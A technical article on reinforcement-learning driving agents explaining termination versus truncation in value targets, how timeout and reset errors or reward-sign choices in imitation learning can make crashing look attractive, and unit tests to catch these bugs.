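A car trained with a well-chosen reward can still crash if the program confuses termination with truncation. The learner counts future reward as zero after termination but estimates it after truncation.

### The learning target at each ending

Most learners improve their value estimates one step at a time. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate V(s) towards a *target*:

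- **ordinary step:** r + γV(s′)
- **termination:** r
- **truncation:** r + γV(s′)

Using the estimate V(s′) in place of rewards that the learner has not observed is called *bootstrapping*. One line of code covers all three cases, with `terminated` equal to 1 at a termination and 0 otherwise:

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

According to Farama Foundation, a common error is to use `done` in place of `terminated`. In older versions of its interface, `done` was a single flag for every kind of ending, so reaching a time limit also set the value of future rewards to zero. When Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, only one handled both termination and time limits correctly.

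According to Farama Foundation's *Env*, each call to `step` in the current interface returns an observation, a reward, separate `terminated` and `truncated` flags, and a dictionary of further information. The training loop should reset the car when either flag is true, but only `terminated` should remove V(s′) from the target. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* suggests combining the flags into `done` as a simple way to update old code. That works for deciding when to reset, but using `done` in the target brings the error back.

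The documentation allows `truncated` for an agent that physically goes out of bounds, which a designer could take to include leaving the road. But a car that leaves the road has failed at its task, so termination is right. Truncation is right when the car reaches the edge of the simulated map, because that edge is a limit of the simulator.

Driving simulators generally follow this division. In highway-env's code, a crash sets `terminated` and the 40-second limit sets `truncated`. MetaDrive does the same, but its `truncate_as_terminate` option sets both flags at the time limit. MetaDrive's documentation discourages using this option.

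### What happens when a timeout counts as a termination

If the learner counts a timeout as a termination, running out of time appears to stop the step penalties, just as a crash does. Suppose a car is stuck behind an obstacle and loses 0.1 per step, with γ = 0.99. The correct value of its state is −10, because the losses would continue without the time limit.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain what a learner sees if it does not know the remaining time. An agent that stays in one state for a whole episode of T steps appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode at each step. With one-step targets, the stuck car's estimated value therefore settles at

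−c/(1 − γ(1 − 1/T))

The table shows the resulting break-even penalties.

| Time limit T | Timeout counted as truncation | Timeout counted as termination |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 10 | 3.4 |
| 200 steps | 10 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 steps | 10 | 9.1 |

With a limit of 200 steps and a collision penalty of 8, the stuck car learns to wait under the faulty program but to crash under the correct one, because 8 is below the true break-even penalty of 10. A team that corrects its code may therefore see the car start crashing, because the error had hidden a fault in the reward. Raising the collision penalty above 10 fixes that fault without restoring the error.

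The error can also create an incentive to crash. In the running example with an arrival reward of 100, arriving is better than crashing even with no collision penalty. But suppose training episodes last only 100 steps and start at different points along the 200-step route. If the learner adds up complete returns and counts timeouts as terminations, a drive from the start of the route appears to lose 6.3 points without earning the arrival reward. Crashing then looks better whenever the collision penalty is below 6.3. With correct bootstrapping, the learner can combine what it learns on the two halves of the route.

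This works only if the estimate at the time limit is reliable. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states, so that the agent also experiences states it could not reach from a fixed start within the limit.

#### Evidence from other tasks

Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. After training in episodes of only 200 time steps, it could hop for at least a million. They also tested the correction in a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, where the agent learned from stored experience. Bootstrapping at the time limit made learning much faster, and the amount of stored experience then had almost no effect. The grid had no crash that could end the episode, so this experiment did not test the incentive to crash.

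#### When the time limit belongs to the task

If the task has a real deadline, such as the car having to arrive within 60 seconds, running out of time is a termination, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. Gymnasium's `TimeAwareObservation` wrapper adds the time to the observation.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit. An agent given the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left, while agents without it learned a fixed behavior for each position.

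With a real deadline, the incentive to crash changes over the course of the episode. If the stuck car has a 200-step deadline and a collision penalty of 8, crashing has a higher return than waiting for the deadline only while more than 160 steps remain. A designer who tests only the last part of an episode would miss the crashes.

### Errors at the moment of reset

Even with the right flags, the learner may receive the wrong next state s′. Many simulators reset the car automatically inside the `step` function, so the observation they return at a time limit already belongs to the next episode. If the learner bootstraps from that observation, it uses the value of a starting state instead of the value of the state where the car was stuck.

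A proposed change to the driving simulator PufferDrive, by tlt18 (2025), documents several such faults. The simulator reset its episodes after 91 steps without signaling this to the learner, which could carry value estimates across the boundary between two unrelated drives. It also periodically loaded new maps and marked each of these interruptions as a termination. The proposed change signals these boundaries to the learner. At a truncation, it adds a discounted value estimate to the last reward, using the estimate from one step earlier because the true final observation is no longer available.

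tlt18 reported faster learning, better final performance and steadier training in a test run. The change also recovered final rewards that the old code had lost or miscalculated, so the improvement may not come from the time limits alone. Losing the final reward is a serious fault in itself, because if that reward contains the collision penalty, the agent receives no penalty for crashing.

PPO programs usually calculate advantages over several steps. The calculation has to stop at every ending, since the next stored step belongs to another drive, but it should set the next value to zero only at a termination. It therefore needs separate flags for endings and terminations.

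### Reporting a collision as a truncation

If termination makes crashing attractive, a designer might report collisions as truncations instead. The ring-road project tried this and dropped it. The explanation below is based on analysis of the learning target, not on an experiment.

If a crash is treated as a truncation, its target is −P + γV(s′), where s′ is the state of the wrecked car. If V(s′) equals the value of driving on, the agent doesn't avoid future negative rewards by crashing, just as when the car drives on after a collision.

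But the simulator resets the car after a wreck, so the car never acts from the wrecked state and the learner never receives a target for V(s′). Its estimate of V(s′) then depends on how the neural network extrapolates from other states. The table uses the running example with a collision penalty of 5 and an arrival reward of 10, where arriving has a return of −7.3.

| Network's estimate for the wrecked car | Apparent return of crashing | Apparently better choice |
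|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | Crash |
| −2.3 | −7.3 | About equal |
| −7.3, the value of driving on | −12.2 | Arrive |
| −500 | −500 | Arrive |

The value estimate for the state after a crash may be near 0 early in training, when many networks output values close to zero, or if the simulator returns a blank image after the crash. In either case, the agent still has an incentive to crash.

The estimate of −500 comes from a feedback loop. The state just before impact is very similar to the wreck, so the network may give both the same value V. If the car always crashes from there, the target for V is −5 + 0.99V, and V settles at −500, as though the car crashed again at every step forever. This estimate deters crashing, but it could also make the agent stay far from every wall and parked car.

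With automatic resets, s′ may also be the first observation of the next episode, so that crashing appears to move the car back to the start in exchange for a collision penalty. For a permanently stuck car with a value of −10, this is worthwhile if the penalty is below about 2.8.

It is safer to let the car keep driving after a collision or to add the later losses to the collision penalty, as described in the previous section. The designer then controls the size of the deterrent, and the training log still records collisions as collisions.

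### Choosing a terminal value other than zero

The value of zero after a termination is a convention. Yin and colleagues treat it as an adjustable setting, V_T. In their model, the absorbing state after the ending gives a reward of (1 − γ)V_T at every step, which adds up to V_T. The target at a termination becomes

r + γV_T

They use the same value, V_T, for every ending, so only a narrow range of values works in a driving task. In the minimal example, the car loses 1 point per step, loses 10 for a collision and needs 50 steps to arrive, with γ = 0.99. Arriving is better than crashing at once only if V_T is below about −77. If V_T is below −100, the car does best by never arriving.

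Giving each type of ending its own terminal value avoids this. If arrival keeps a value of zero and a collision gets any value below about −30, arriving is better than either crashing at once or driving on forever.

A terminal value for collisions is equivalent to a collision penalty. If the crash step has no other reward and the designer sets its terminal value to −P/γ, the target is

0 + γ × (−P/γ) = −P

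A terminal value of −P/γ for a crash gives the same target as subtracting P from the reward on the crash step and using a terminal value of zero. For P = 12 and γ = 0.99, the terminal value is −12.12. The agent's best policy is the same either way, so all the earlier rules for choosing P apply.

A program that clips rewards would shrink a crash penalty of 12 but leave the terminal value intact, provided it adds the terminal value after clipping. If the program rescales rewards, the designer has to rescale the terminal value by the same factor. Logged returns will leave out the terminal value unless the program adds it, so a crash will look less bad in the log than it is in training.

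Yin and colleagues also propose adjusting the stored rewards so that discounted returns increase with undiscounted ones. This would not help in the minimal example, because crashing at once has the higher undiscounted return (−10 compared with −50).

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Some agents learn their reward from recordings of an expert. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. Several formulas turn D into a reward that is higher for steps that look more like the expert's, but the rewards differ in sign.

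| Discriminator's estimate D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (probably the agent) | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 (cannot tell) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 (probably the expert) | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three columns rank the steps in the same order, but −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it rewards the agent for prolonging an episode. The formula log D is never positive, so it rewards the agent for ending one, and a designer who uses it may create an incentive to crash without choosing any step penalty.

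With log D as the reward, even a driver that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert loses 0.69 points per step. If the discriminator gives a crash a D of 0.01, the crash loses 4.6 points once, which this driver would lose in seven steps of ordinary driving. Even with a D of 0.0001, the crash would lose fewer points than 15 steps of ordinary driving.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) describe how strongly the reward's sign can affect behavior. They fixed the discriminator at 0.5 for every step, so that it carried no information about the expert, and used the positive reward formula. The simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score because it gained reward by staying upright.

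The formula in the last column can give positive or negative rewards, but the problem remains early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent at this stage, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly end their episodes early to avoid more of them. The poor lane-keeper from the earlier sections has the same incentive to end its episode early.

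#### Learning the reward after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the absorbing state. Their program adds this state to the end of each terminated expert and agent episode and marks it with an extra number in the observation. The discriminator then scores how closely the absorbing state resembles the expert's behaviour. Episodes that reach a time limit do not receive the extra state.

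The program effectively learns the terminal value instead of assuming it is zero. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried calculating it directly from the learned reward, but training was much less stable. In tests with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations, the positive formula failed completely without the correction, while their full method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

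The correction has a weakness in driving because arrivals and crashes lead to the same absorbing state. If every expert drive ends on arrival, the expert's data contain that state, and the discriminator cannot distinguish a car that crashed from one that arrived once either is in that state. One possible solution is to mark the absorbing states for arrivals and crashes with different numbers, so that only the arrival state appears in the expert's data.

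#### Tasks with good and bad endings

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested this weakness in five small grid worlds. Two had only one ending, the goal. The other three also had bad endings, such as opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives success rates for three of the five worlds, from three training runs per method and 20 test episodes per run.

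| Reward | Empty room, goal only | Four doors, one correct | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, log D | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 97% | 97% |

With positive rewards, the agents kept going until the time limit. Negative rewards worked perfectly in the empty room, where the only way to end the episode was to succeed. In the rooms with bad endings, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. A designer would expect the same pattern from a car that crashes to end an episode.

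Jena and colleagues conclude that neutral rewards overcome both biases, which seems to conflict with the early endings that Kostrikov and colleagues describe for the same formula. The theoretical argument for neutral rewards assumes a perfect discriminator that rewards every expert action and penalises every other action. Under that assumption, an agent that can already choose some expert actions gains by continuing. An untrained driver can rarely choose expert actions, and real drives are much longer than the demonstrations in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, which lasted about ten steps. Their success rates are also uncertain because they trained each method only three times, and their version of the absorbing-state method used a different learning algorithm from the original.

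None of these experiments involved cars. For a driving agent, it is safer to keep an explicit collision penalty alongside the learned reward and compare that penalty with the agent's measured loss per step, since the discriminator changes throughout training.

#### A pair of tests for termination bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a quick test for the bias in a learning program. The test has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In the EarlyTerm+ version, every step earns 1 point, so the agent should keep going. In EarlyTerm−, every step loses 1 point, so it should end the episode at once.

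They ran three implementations of GAIL on both versions. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A designer therefore can't tell which bias a program has just from knowing that it implements GAIL. Testing on only one version would have made a biased program look correct.

### Unit tests for a driving project

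Freire and colleagues compare such tasks to unit tests, which are short automatic checks of individual parts of a program. The following tests cover the errors in this section, and most need no training.

Each ending should have a scripted drive that tests `terminated`, `truncated` and the recorded reason. MetaDrive's time-limit test, for example, runs a car with no steering or acceleration and checks that only `truncated` becomes true at step 500. Gymnasium's `check_env()` function can check that an environment follows the interface, but not whether leaving the road should count as a failure.

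You can check the targets by replacing the value network with a function that always returns −10, setting γ to 0.99, and passing these stored steps through the learning code.

| Stored step | Reward | Correct target | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1 | −10 | – |
| Time limit | −0.1 | −10 | −0.1 if counted as a termination |
| Collision | −12 | −12 | −21.9 if counted as a truncation |
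| Collision on the last permitted step | −12 | −12 | −21.9 if the time limit takes priority |

In the last case both flags should be true, and `terminated` determines the target.

**Tests for the final observation and reward.** Two tests can check that the final step is recorded correctly. In the first, the time limit expires with the car at a recognisable position far from the start. The stored next observation, s′, should show that position, not the starting position of the next episode. In the second, the car crashes, and the full collision penalty should reach the learner after any clipping or rescaling.

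You can test whether the program handles time limits correctly by training only the value estimate for a car that always stands still, loses 0.1 per step and reaches a time limit of 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, the estimate should approach −10. If it settles near −6.7 with one-step targets, or averages about −5.7 with complete returns, the program is treating timeouts as terminations.

To check for **termination bias** in an agent that learns its reward from demonstrations, it helps to run both EarlyTerm versions. The next test is to add a second ending that the expert never uses, as in the lava room, and check that the agent still reaches the goal. These tests should be repeated after changing the reward formula or the imitation-learning library, since either change can reverse the sign of the reward.
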